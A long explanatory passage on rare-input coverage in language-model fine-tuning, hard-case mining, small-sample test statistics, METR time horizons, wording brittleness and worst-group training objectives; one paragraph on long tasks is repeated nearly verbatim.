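# Coverage and hard-case mining in fine-tuning data, and why demonstrations overstate reliability on rare inputs

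## What coverage, tails and hard cases mean in fine-tuning data

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. Developers then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. What that set contains strongly influences where the assistant is reliable.

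A model's deployment distribution is the set of inputs it receives in real use, together with how often each occurs. A few kinds of request make up most of it. The tail consists of the rare inputs, such as odd file formats, minority languages and questions that one person asks once. Fine-tuning data usually cover common requests well but contain few examples from the tail, so a model can handle nearly everything people try in a demonstration and still fail on inputs that nobody thought to try.

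Developers have two main remedies. Representative sampling draws training and test inputs at the frequencies they have in real use, while hard-case mining searches for inputs that the current model gets wrong. Neither can replace the other, because mined failures don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use, and a representative sample of practical size contains very few of the rare inputs.

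### From pretrained model to assistant

A pretrained model doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give, such as the question about France paired with "The capital of France is Paris." As in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), but developers usually count only the predictions inside the answer. According to Lambert, SFT trains the model to predict what comes next when the preceding text is close to examples it has seen. Much of the trouble with rare inputs comes from this dependence on similar examples.

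Many requests have no single right answer, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. This is why some fine-tuning data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, one of them marked as better. For example, the prompt might come from someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer tells them to practise their slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through and advises rest over cramming. A labeler might mark the second, warmer answer as better.

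Developers then train a reward model on many such pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. If the chosen answer gets the score r_c and the rejected one r_r, the standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a labeler would choose as the labeler in fact did:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted probability that a labeler prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the choices labelers made. The score is an extrapolation for an answer unlike any that labelers compared.

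In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, called rollouts, to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from the model that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

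OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this kind of training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with contractor-written answers for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and another 31,000 for reinforcement learning, with no human-written or human-ranked answers. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as verifying a sum or running code against its tests, supplies the score. Lambert also describes several recent models whose makers trained separate specialists and then merged their skills into one model. Someone still has to choose the prompts at every stage.

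### Rare, hard and severe

People who worry about "edge cases" tend to mean one of three things, and often slide between them. An input is rare if it seldom occurs in use. It is hard if the current model often gets it wrong. It is severe if a wrong answer does great damage. Each property can occur without the other two, as some invented cases show:

- A request for a limerick about a sewing-machine bobbin is rare. A competent model manages it, and a bad limerick hurts nobody.
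- "Make this birthday message funnier" is a common request. If readers find most of a model's jokes flat, the request is hard for that model, but the cost of a flat joke is small.
- "How much paracetamol can I take in a day?" is a common question with a well-documented answer that a good model nearly always gives correctly. A wrong answer could destroy someone's liver.

The three properties are separate factors in the expected harm from a model's mistakes. For each input x, let p(x) be its share of real use, f(x) the model's failure rate on it and h(x) the harm a failure does. The expected harm per request is the sum over all inputs of p(x) × f(x) × h(x). If a slice (a subset of inputs that share some property) accounts for one request in 10,000 and the model fails on it half the time, it adds 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure rate, too little to notice in a headline accuracy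 figure. Whether those failures matter depends almost entirely on how much harm each one does.

Hayden, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion* that "longtail" has no single definition, and they offer two reasonable ones, rare in the training data and disproportionately difficult for a given model. Neither definition includes severity. Their "rare" also refers to the training data, while the tail as defined above refers to use. The two can differ, since questions about a product launched last month may be common in use but absent from the training data.

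A high failure rate, for its part, can have quite different causes. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, worked on Waymo's driving data, where a detector has to find vehicles in laser scans. A detector may do badly on an oddly shaped trailer because it has seen few of them, and more examples can fix that. It may also do badly on a distant car that is mostly hidden behind something else, and there more examples won't help much, because the information isn't in the scan. (They reserve the word "hard" for this second, irreducible sort, which is narrower than a high failure rate.)

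The difference between rare and difficult objects affected what Jiang and colleagues' searches found. They trained five detectors from different starting points and selected the objects on which the five disagreed most. Large vehicles, which they used to represent rare objects, made up 13.7% of the selection, against 2.6% of a random draw. When they discarded objects that were far away or had few laser points, the share rose to 24.6%. A separate search used the true labels to find the detector's errors, but the difficult objects it turned up did little to improve the detector. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) identified rare images without using the detector. A second model described each image in keywords, and *VLMine* treated images with uncommon keywords as rare. This signal differed from those based on model uncertainty.

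All of that evidence is about images, and language data may not behave the same way. But preference data does contain something like the hidden car. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model may "fail" on some pairs only because people have no settled preference for it to learn.

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so one prompt can produce ninety-nine good rollouts and one terrible one. "Tail failure" can therefore mean a failure on a rare input, or a rare failure among repeated answers to one input, even an ordinary one. Testing many different prompts with one rollout each is better suited to finding failures on rare inputs, while repeatedly sampling a single prompt can only find rare failures among its answers.

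### Coverage of inputs and coverage of answers

Coverage is the extent to which a dataset includes the inputs and answers that matter when the model is used. "Good coverage" means little unless we know whether it refers to inputs or answers, and to training or test data. InstructGPT is a useful example because Ouyang and colleagues documented enough of their data to examine each kind of coverage.

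InstructGPT's training prompts came mostly from customers of OpenAI's API, and over 96% of the dataset was in English, so coverage of other languages was thin. The model still sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could summarize code and answer questions about it, although such prompts were very rare in the fine-tuning data. A gap in input coverage makes failure more likely but not certain, so knowing what the training data contain is not enough to identify a model's weak spots.

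Coverage of answers in training is a separate matter. For each prompt in the reward model's data, labelers ranked between four and nine answers, and every ranking yields all the pairs it contains, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine. The dataset therefore held hundreds of thousands of pairs but only 33,000 prompts, and a count of pairs says little about input coverage. Most of the ranked answers came from models trained with SFT alone. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward new kinds of answer, which the reward model has to score although labelers compared few like them. (Learning theory has formal conditions for when gaps of this kind do damage.)

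Ouyang and colleagues drew their main test prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. This is good practice because it avoids rewarding a model for having seen one person's habits. But the test customers used the same service as the training customers. If a kind of input was missing from the training prompts because those customers never sent it, it was probably missing from the test prompts too, and the test score would not show the gap. Evaluators who read only one rollout per prompt also miss the other answers the model might give to the same prompt.

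One of Lambert's principles of SFT is that the best prompts resemble the tasks the model will face. InstructGPT offers some support. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public compilations of language-processing tasks, using roughly a million examples each time. On customers' prompts, those models did slightly worse than the one fine-tuned on 13,000 SFT prompts. The comparison doesn't isolate input coverage, though, because the answers also came from different sources. Contractors wrote the answers in the smaller dataset, while those in FLAN and T0 came from existing task datasets. The smaller dataset also wasn't a representative sample of real use, since contractors had written most of its prompts and only a minority came from customers.

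### The hard-case mining loop

Hard-case mining starts from the model's mistakes. For example, an assistant that answers questions about spreadsheets might read "1,250 kg" in a German lab report as 1250 kilograms, when the comma is a decimal separator and the sample weighs 1.25 kilograms.

1. Run the current model on a large pool of inputs, such as logged requests about spreadsheets.
2. Find the errors, with human graders, an automatic check or complaints from users.
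3. Search for similar cases. One misread weight is an anecdote; the developers want other documents with decimal commas, in Polish and Portuguese as well as German, with prices and doses as well as weights.
4. Label them. A person writes the right answer, which gives an SFT record, or marks the better of two rollouts, which gives a preference pair. Existing labels need checking at this point as well: among the rarest objects in Waymo's data, Jiang and colleagues found some whose labels were simply wrong.
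5. Retrain, normally with ordinary data mixed in.
6. Test on fresh cases that played no part in the earlier steps, and on ordinary inputs too, in case the model now reads American thousands as decimals.

Developers then repeat the process with the new model, which will make different errors. Each round needs a fresh test rather than a rerun of the failures from step 2. Those inputs were selected because the model happened to fail on them, so when answers vary between rollouts, even an unchanged model will get some of them right on a second try.

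The method comes from computer vision. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, built a system at MIT that slid a small window across an image and classified each patch as face or non-face. Faces were easy to collect, but a representative set of non-faces was hard to assemble because nearly every patch of every picture is one. So they began with a small set of non-faces, trained the classifier, ran it on random images, added every patch it had misclassified as a face, and trained again. They called this a "boot-strap" strategy. The final training set had 47,316 patches, of which 4,150 were faces. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, used the same strategy in another face detector to avoid having to choose by hand a set of examples that spanned everything that isn't a face.

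Twenty years later, the imbalance remained, with up to 100,000 background patches for every object in some detectors. The old loop now slowed training badly because it froze a deep network during each search for errors. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) moved the search inside each training step. A step took two images with about 4,000 candidate regions between them, computed the model's loss (its measure of error) on every region, dropped near-duplicates and trained on the 128 regions with the highest loss. On a standard benchmark, with one of the two networks tested, this raised mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, by 2.4 points over hand-tuned rules for picking regions.

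These researchers had two advantages over anyone mining a language model's errors. First, they could recognize errors easily, because a person can see at a glance whether a patch contains a face, and by 2016 the training images came with every object already marked. Deciding whether a paragraph about German tenancy law is wrong may take a lawyer. Second, their pool contained nearly everything they needed, since ordinary photographs are full of things that aren't faces. Mining can only return what is in the pool, so if nobody has uploaded a German lab report, running the model over the logs will not find one.

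### What counts as a demonstration

A demonstration is a small number of inputs shown with the model's outputs, such as in a launch video, a few screenshots or a ten-minute session with a prospective customer. (The InstructGPT paper uses the word differently, for the answers that contractors wrote as training data.) The presenter usually chooses the inputs, and often chooses which of the model's outputs to show for each one. This selection need not be dishonest. Someone explaining what a system does will naturally pick clear, typical requests, and its training data represent those best.

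Sung and Poggio tested the same face detector on two sets of pictures, neither of which contained faces from its training data. On 301 good-quality mugshots, which they called a "best case", it found 96.3% of the faces. On 23 more representative pictures, some of them low-quality newspaper scans, it found 79.9% of 149 faces. They also printed some sample results, as one would in a demonstration, including a picture in which the detector missed Geordi, a character whose opaque metal visor hides his eyes. Few presenters would include a miss, and even when one does, a dozen examples are too few to put a useful limit on the failure rate for rare inputs.

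## Statistics: what a demonstration or a small test can show

Suppose that 99% of an assistant's conversations are ordinary and that it fails in 0.1% of them. The other 1% are unusual, and there it fails 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any assistant with a weak spot. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.00099 + 0.00200 = 0.00299, or 0.299%

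The unusual slice is 1% of the conversations and produces two thirds of the failures.

Suppose someone tests the assistant on twenty conversations picked at random from real use. Each goes well with probability 0.99701, so all twenty go well with probability 0.99701^20, or about 94%. About 82% of such tests include no unusual conversations. If the developers had repaired the unusual slice so that it failed only 0.1% of the time, the same rate as the rest, the assistant would pass 98% of the time instead of 94%. A clean run of twenty is therefore almost no help in telling the repaired assistant from the unrepaired one. At a million conversations a day, though, the unrepaired assistant fails about 2,990 times daily and the repaired one about 1,000 times.

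A failure among the twenty would be far more informative than twenty successes, since a test this small can do little to support a claim of 99.9% reliability. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time has only a 2% chance of failing even once in twenty conversations, so one failure would be a good reason to doubt the claim.

### The rule of three

How high could the failure rate be after a test with no failures at all? Call the true rate p and the number of independent trials n. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

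(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. (This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. To calculate that, we would also need to say how plausible each rate was before the test.)

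With 300 clean trials the limit is 1%, and with 30,000 it is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The table applies the rule to random samples of conversations, using exact values where n is small.

| Random conversations, none failed | Upper limit on overall failure rate | Unusual conversations expected in the sample | Upper limit for the unusual slice | Chance that the invented assistant has a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
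| 20 | 14% | 0.2 | none | 94% |
| 300 | 1% | 3 | 63% | 41% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 | 1% | practically zero |

The broken assistant passes a test of 300 conversations 41% of the time. The sample contains about three unusual conversations, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% on such conversations. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 unusual conversations, or about 30,000 random ones. Even then, a type of conversation that makes up one in 10,000 would appear only three times, and its limit would again be 63%.

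Testers who can recognize unusual conversations can select them directly. Testing fourteen of them gives a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, whereas random sampling needs just over 1,000 conversations for the same chance. To estimate the overall failure rate from the fourteen, testers also need to know how common such conversations are. Reweighted sampling uses that frequency to adjust the estimate.

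### What the rule assumes, and how presenters break it

The rule of three applies when the trials are independent random draws from the deployment distribution, the graders notice every failure, and neither the model nor its use changes after the test.

Ordinary tests often break these assumptions. Suppose the 300 conversations come from 30 customers, each of whom asks much the same thing in ten conversations. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10% rather than 1%. If graders miss half of the failures, the limit doubles.

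Demonstrations also introduce selection bias, because the presenter chooses the prompts. If a presenter picks 300 ordinary prompts and gets 300 good answers, the result puts an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for ordinary conversations but no limit on the rate for unusual ones. The overall failure rate in this example still can't be much above 2%, because unusual conversations are so rare that failing all of them would add only one percentage point. That might satisfy someone who cares only about the average, but not a customer whose conversations are all unusual.

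A demonstration shows even less about reliability when the presenter has chosen the prompts in rehearsal. A presenter who tries thirty prompts beforehand and keeps the ten that worked has ten successes to show, even though the model failed on the other twenty. The failure rate can't be estimated from those ten alone, because the audience would have seen ten successes across a wide range of failure rates.

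Presenters can also choose which of several sampled answers to show. Suppose each answer to some unusual prompt has an independent 20% chance of being bad. If the presenter samples five answers and shows the best, the audience sees a bad one only when all five are bad, which has probability 0.2^5 = 0.00032. A failure rate of one in five then looks like one in 3,125. The audience still learns that the model can produce a good answer to that prompt, but they would have to see all five answers to estimate how often it does.

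### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Many assistants now carry out tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps, and small error rates accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.99% of the time.

If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, and any error makes the task fail, a hundred-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Real tasks often succeed more often than that. A coding agent that runs its tests can find and fix a bug it wrote twenty steps earlier. Errors may also cluster in a few tasks, which leaves more tasks without errors for the same average error rate per step. A demonstration of a ten-step task is still weak evidence about a hundred-step one, because an agent with a 1% error rate per step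 would complete the ten-step task about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

Repeated attempts at one task can make a model look either better or worse than a single attempt does. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 99.97% of the time, while all five succeed only 33% of the time. The first number matters when something can reliably pick out the good attempt, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. The second is more relevant if the assistant will do the same job every week with nobody checking.

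OpenAI used the stricter measure when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports. Its average accuracy per attempt could be from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once. The share it answered correctly at least once could be from 62.5% to 100%.

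### METR's time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon in the same way. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take the professionals two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

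A model's time horizon can be much shorter at the 80% threshold than at the 50% threshold. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as giving the same model an 80% horizon of 4 hours. OpenAI's older GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that cites METR's report on the model. GPT-5's 50% horizon was thus about five and a half times as long as its 80% horizon.

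The gap between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons is too large for simple compounding to explain. If the model ran a constant risk of a fatal error for every minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), but it is less than a fifth. Tasks of the same length must therefore vary a good deal in difficulty for the model, as METR's repeated runs show. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone could repeat a demonstration many times on one of the tasks it always completes and never see a failure.

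People who want to rely on a model without checking its work would presumably want to know its 99% horizon. METR doesn't report one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, for which good human timings are hard to get. The result would also depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks. In a rough calculation from GPT-5's two published figures, extending a curve of the kind METR uses gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, while assuming a constant risk per minute, starting from the 50% horizon, gives 2 minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are alike, but the growth rate doesn't give their current length.

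Even the 50% horizon has become hard to estimate for strong models. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for Mythos Preview. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The main reason is that there are too few long tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the models it discussed, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon noticeably. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, even a perfect score on 14 independent tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of 19%.

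The analysis also affects the estimates. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's move to a larger task suite in January raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11% (METR, 2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AIs hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A horizon in that range, such as GPT-5's 25 minutes, is therefore especially uncertain, because a slight change in ability could move it a long way.

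METR's tasks may also fail to cover the inputs that come up in real use. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which notes that very few of the tasks are punishing. An agent can often recover from a mistake in METR's tasks, but a mistaken payment or a deleted database may be harder to undo.

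Naam compared the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. He estimated that the AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The comparison is rough, and part of the gap arises because METR's hired professionals start without knowing the project and can take up to ten times as long as someone who knows it. But the remaining difference is large, and it's in the direction one would expect if tidy tasks make a model look more reliable than it is in use.

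In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

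### The same question in different words

A test usually includes one wording of each question, while users supply many. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters. (The study was released in March 2026, and the figures here are from the October revision.) They took questions from well-known benchmarks and altered them in ways that shouldn't change the right answer. Some versions had typos, split words or extra spaces, and some had quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Others included added material such as a persona, or a question rephrased by GPT-4o.

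Rephrasing questions did surprisingly little harm. For each kind of change, Romanou and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy from the original wording to the worst version, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. With rephrased questions, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 percentage points and the six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) lost at most 1.18. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66. Changing individual words did more harm, lowering accuracy by 6.49 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5. Padding lowered accuracy by 21.61 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, but hardly affected GPT-5.

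Rephrasing may have had a small effect partly because GPT-4o did it. Romanou and colleagues note that a language model tends to standardize the text it rewrites, which could make a question easier for another language model. People rephrase things in stranger ways. The typos, however, were harsher than most people's, since the default setting gave every word an even chance of corruption. These drops are also worst cases from single runs, and the lowest of several noisy scores will usually look bad even if the changes have no effect.

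Romanou and colleagues also separated two sources of variation that an average score conceals. Let Y be 1 when an answer is correct and 0 when it's wrong. Then

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question across its versions

Two models can each be right 90% of the time but differ in how their errors are spread. If a model gets nine in ten questions right in every version and the rest wrong in every version, all its variance lies between questions. If it instead gets every question right in nine versions out of ten, all its variance lies within questions. Romanou and colleagues call the share of variance within questions "brittleness". It was roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Because they ran each version only once, some of that share may be ordinary randomness in the models' answers.

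In a demonstration, the presenter can rely on the first model in that example after finding questions that work, but the second may fail on a question that worked in rehearsal if someone in the audience words it slightly differently. A test with one wording per question gives both models the same score. Such a test can also rank models in the wrong order. In 63% of cases, a single kind of alteration changed the ranking of the six open models.

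Both commercial models now have stronger successors, and GPT-5 had little chance to reason before answering. But more reasoning may not fix the problem. When Romanou and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its accuracy improved, but the average loss from three damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

### Does robustness come with performance?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this sensitivity is mostly due to task difficulty. They claim that once a model has mastered a task, it gives the same answers however people present the questions, and that researchers could spend less effort measuring robustness separately. If they are right, a high score on an ordinary test is much better evidence of reliability than Brittlebench suggests.

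The study tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, from film-review sentiment to graduate-level science. Each example appeared in 24 configurations, which varied the phrasing, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the amount of meaningless noise and the randomness of the model's sampling. A model counted as consistent on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

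That's a strong correlation, but part of it follows from how the two measures are defined. A model that is always right is also always consistent, so the measures have to meet at 100%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues try to rule out a trivial explanation by comparing the models with a random baseline, which treats the 24 answers as independent draws with the model's overall accuracy. On the film reviews, the baseline's consistency is 33% to 54%, while the models' is 81% to 94%. But the baseline assumes that every review is equally hard. If most are easy and a few are ambiguous, errors will concentrate on the ambiguous ones, and a model will beat the baseline even if it isn't especially robust.

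Their own results also show that accuracy alone doesn't measure how consistently a model answers. On the film reviews, where every model was between 95% and 97% accurate, 6% to 19% of reviews still received at least one differing answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

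A model can also be consistent because it is nearly always wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, as further support. ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's marks vary across versions of a question. On its FinQA questions, which are about financial reports, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness of the fourteen models but an accuracy of only 4%.

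The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions. Romanou and colleagues found less total variance in the stronger commercial models, much as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would predict, although wording still accounted for a good part of what remained. The studies differ more over why wording matters. Romanou and colleagues suggest that wording dominates on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the open models tested by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues averaged only 45% on GPQA, so guessing seems a likelier explanation, at least for models like those. A model that can't tell which of two answers is right may switch between them when someone adds a blank line to the prompt.

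Suppose robustness does largely follow performance on a given task. An assistant handles many tasks, and the invented one at the start of this section is 99.7% accurate overall but 80% accurate on its unusual slice. Based on the overall score, developers would expect it to be nearly always consistent, but users in the unusual slice should expect much less consistency. To apply the claim to those users, developers would first have to measure accuracy on that slice. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used 100 examples per dataset, so a kind of input that makes up 1% of a dataset would appear about once.

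## Learning theory: how gaps in training data become failures

Fine-tuning usually minimizes the average loss over the training examples. If a slice makes up a fraction e of those examples, the average is

L = (1 − e) × L_rest + e × L_slice

so the slice contributes only e times its own loss. Take a slice that makes up 1% of the data. Halving its loss from 2 to 1 lowers the average by 0.01, while trimming the loss on everything else from 0.50 to 0.48 lowers it by almost 0.02. When the two improvements compete, training favours a slight polish on common inputs over a large repair to rare ones.

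Common and rare training examples compete only when the model can't fit both. A large network can often fit every example, including the rare ones. Its reliability on rare inputs then depends on whether what it learned from a few rare examples carries over to new ones.

### Average, reweighted and worst-group objectives

Suppose developers can sort the training data into groups. Let p_g be the share of group g and L_g its average loss. They could then minimize any of these:

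- Average: the sum over groups of p_g × L_g
- Reweighted: the sum over groups of w_g × p_g × L_g, with weights w_g that the developers choose
- Worst-group: the largest L_g

A common weight is w_g = 1/p_g, which makes every group count equally. The table compares three invented models on these objectives, using failure rates in place of losses. Model A is the assistant from the previous section, whose unusual conversations make up 1% of the total.

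| Model | Ordinary | Unusual | Average | Equal weights (mean of the two groups) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 20% | 0.299% | 10.05% | 20% |
| B | 0.5% | 5% | 0.545% | 2.75% | 5% |
| C | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Each objective leads to a different choice. A is best under the average objective, which sacrifices performance on the unusual slice. B is best under equal weights, but at a million conversations a day it fails about 5,450 times, compared with 2,990 for A. Equal weighting also makes each unusual example count 99 times as much as an ordinary one, so a few wrong labels in the slice can do real damage. C is best under the worst-group objective, but it fails 40,000 times a day. Improving any group except the worst also doesn't improve the score on this objective, which is a problem if the worst group's failures have causes that training can't fix, like the hidden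 cars in Waymo's scans.

None of the three objectives is correct in general. If developers know how much harm a failure does in each group, they can weight the groups accordingly, but they still need to know what the groups are.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the worst-group objective in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, which shifts weight toward whichever group is currently doing worst. It then scales the model's update by the weight of the example's group.

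The experiments used three datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, made for them by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, water birds usually appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" usually appear in the contradictions, and only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples contain such a word when the sentence does follow.

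Ordinary training on Waterbirds gave 97.3% accuracy on test pictures overall but 60.0% on the worst group. Accuracy on the training pictures was 100% for every group, so the training loss did not reveal the problem and group DRO had almost nothing to correct. At this stage, group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9% but made practically no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI.

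Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameters, so that the network could no longer fit everything. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, so it now favored the common groups. It reached 97.6% accuracy on the Waterbirds training set but only 35.7% on the worst group, whose test accuracy fell to 21.3%. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 84.6% test accuracy on the worst group and 96.6% overall.

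In a further comparison, they tuned each method separately. The figures are test accuracies, with the overall figure first and the worst group second.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

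Equal weights achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but none on MultiNLI, the only language task. Better weights might not have helped there, because for networks like these there may be no fixed set of weights whose best solution is also the best for the worst group. Group DRO helped on all three datasets but lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These classifiers were trained on data with four or six groups, and Sagawa and colleagues knew in advance which shortcut to worry about. Nobody has a comparable list of groups for a general-purpose assistant. If the developers haven't thought of German lab reports as a group, group DRO can't raise their weight.

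### When a slice has one example

Reweighting a slice of 56 pictures is at least possible, but a dataset may contain only one example of a rarer kind. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that accurate prediction can require memorizing such an example, even though the example may turn out to be useless.

Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. A few are common and many are rare, so a dataset of n examples will contain some subpopulations exactly once. Suppose the label of one of these singletons can't be inferred from the other data. If its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all inputs, learning the label improves future accuracy by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, learning the label gains almost nothing. The learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so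 if it skips the useless singletons, it will skip the useful ones too.

He defines memorization by comparing two training runs. For example i, it is

P(model labels i correctly, trained on all the data) − P(model labels i correctly, trained without i)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it was in the training set. The cost of failing to fit singletons is then

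expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once. A subpopulation with frequency α appears once in n draws with probability proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so averaging α with those weights gives

τ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

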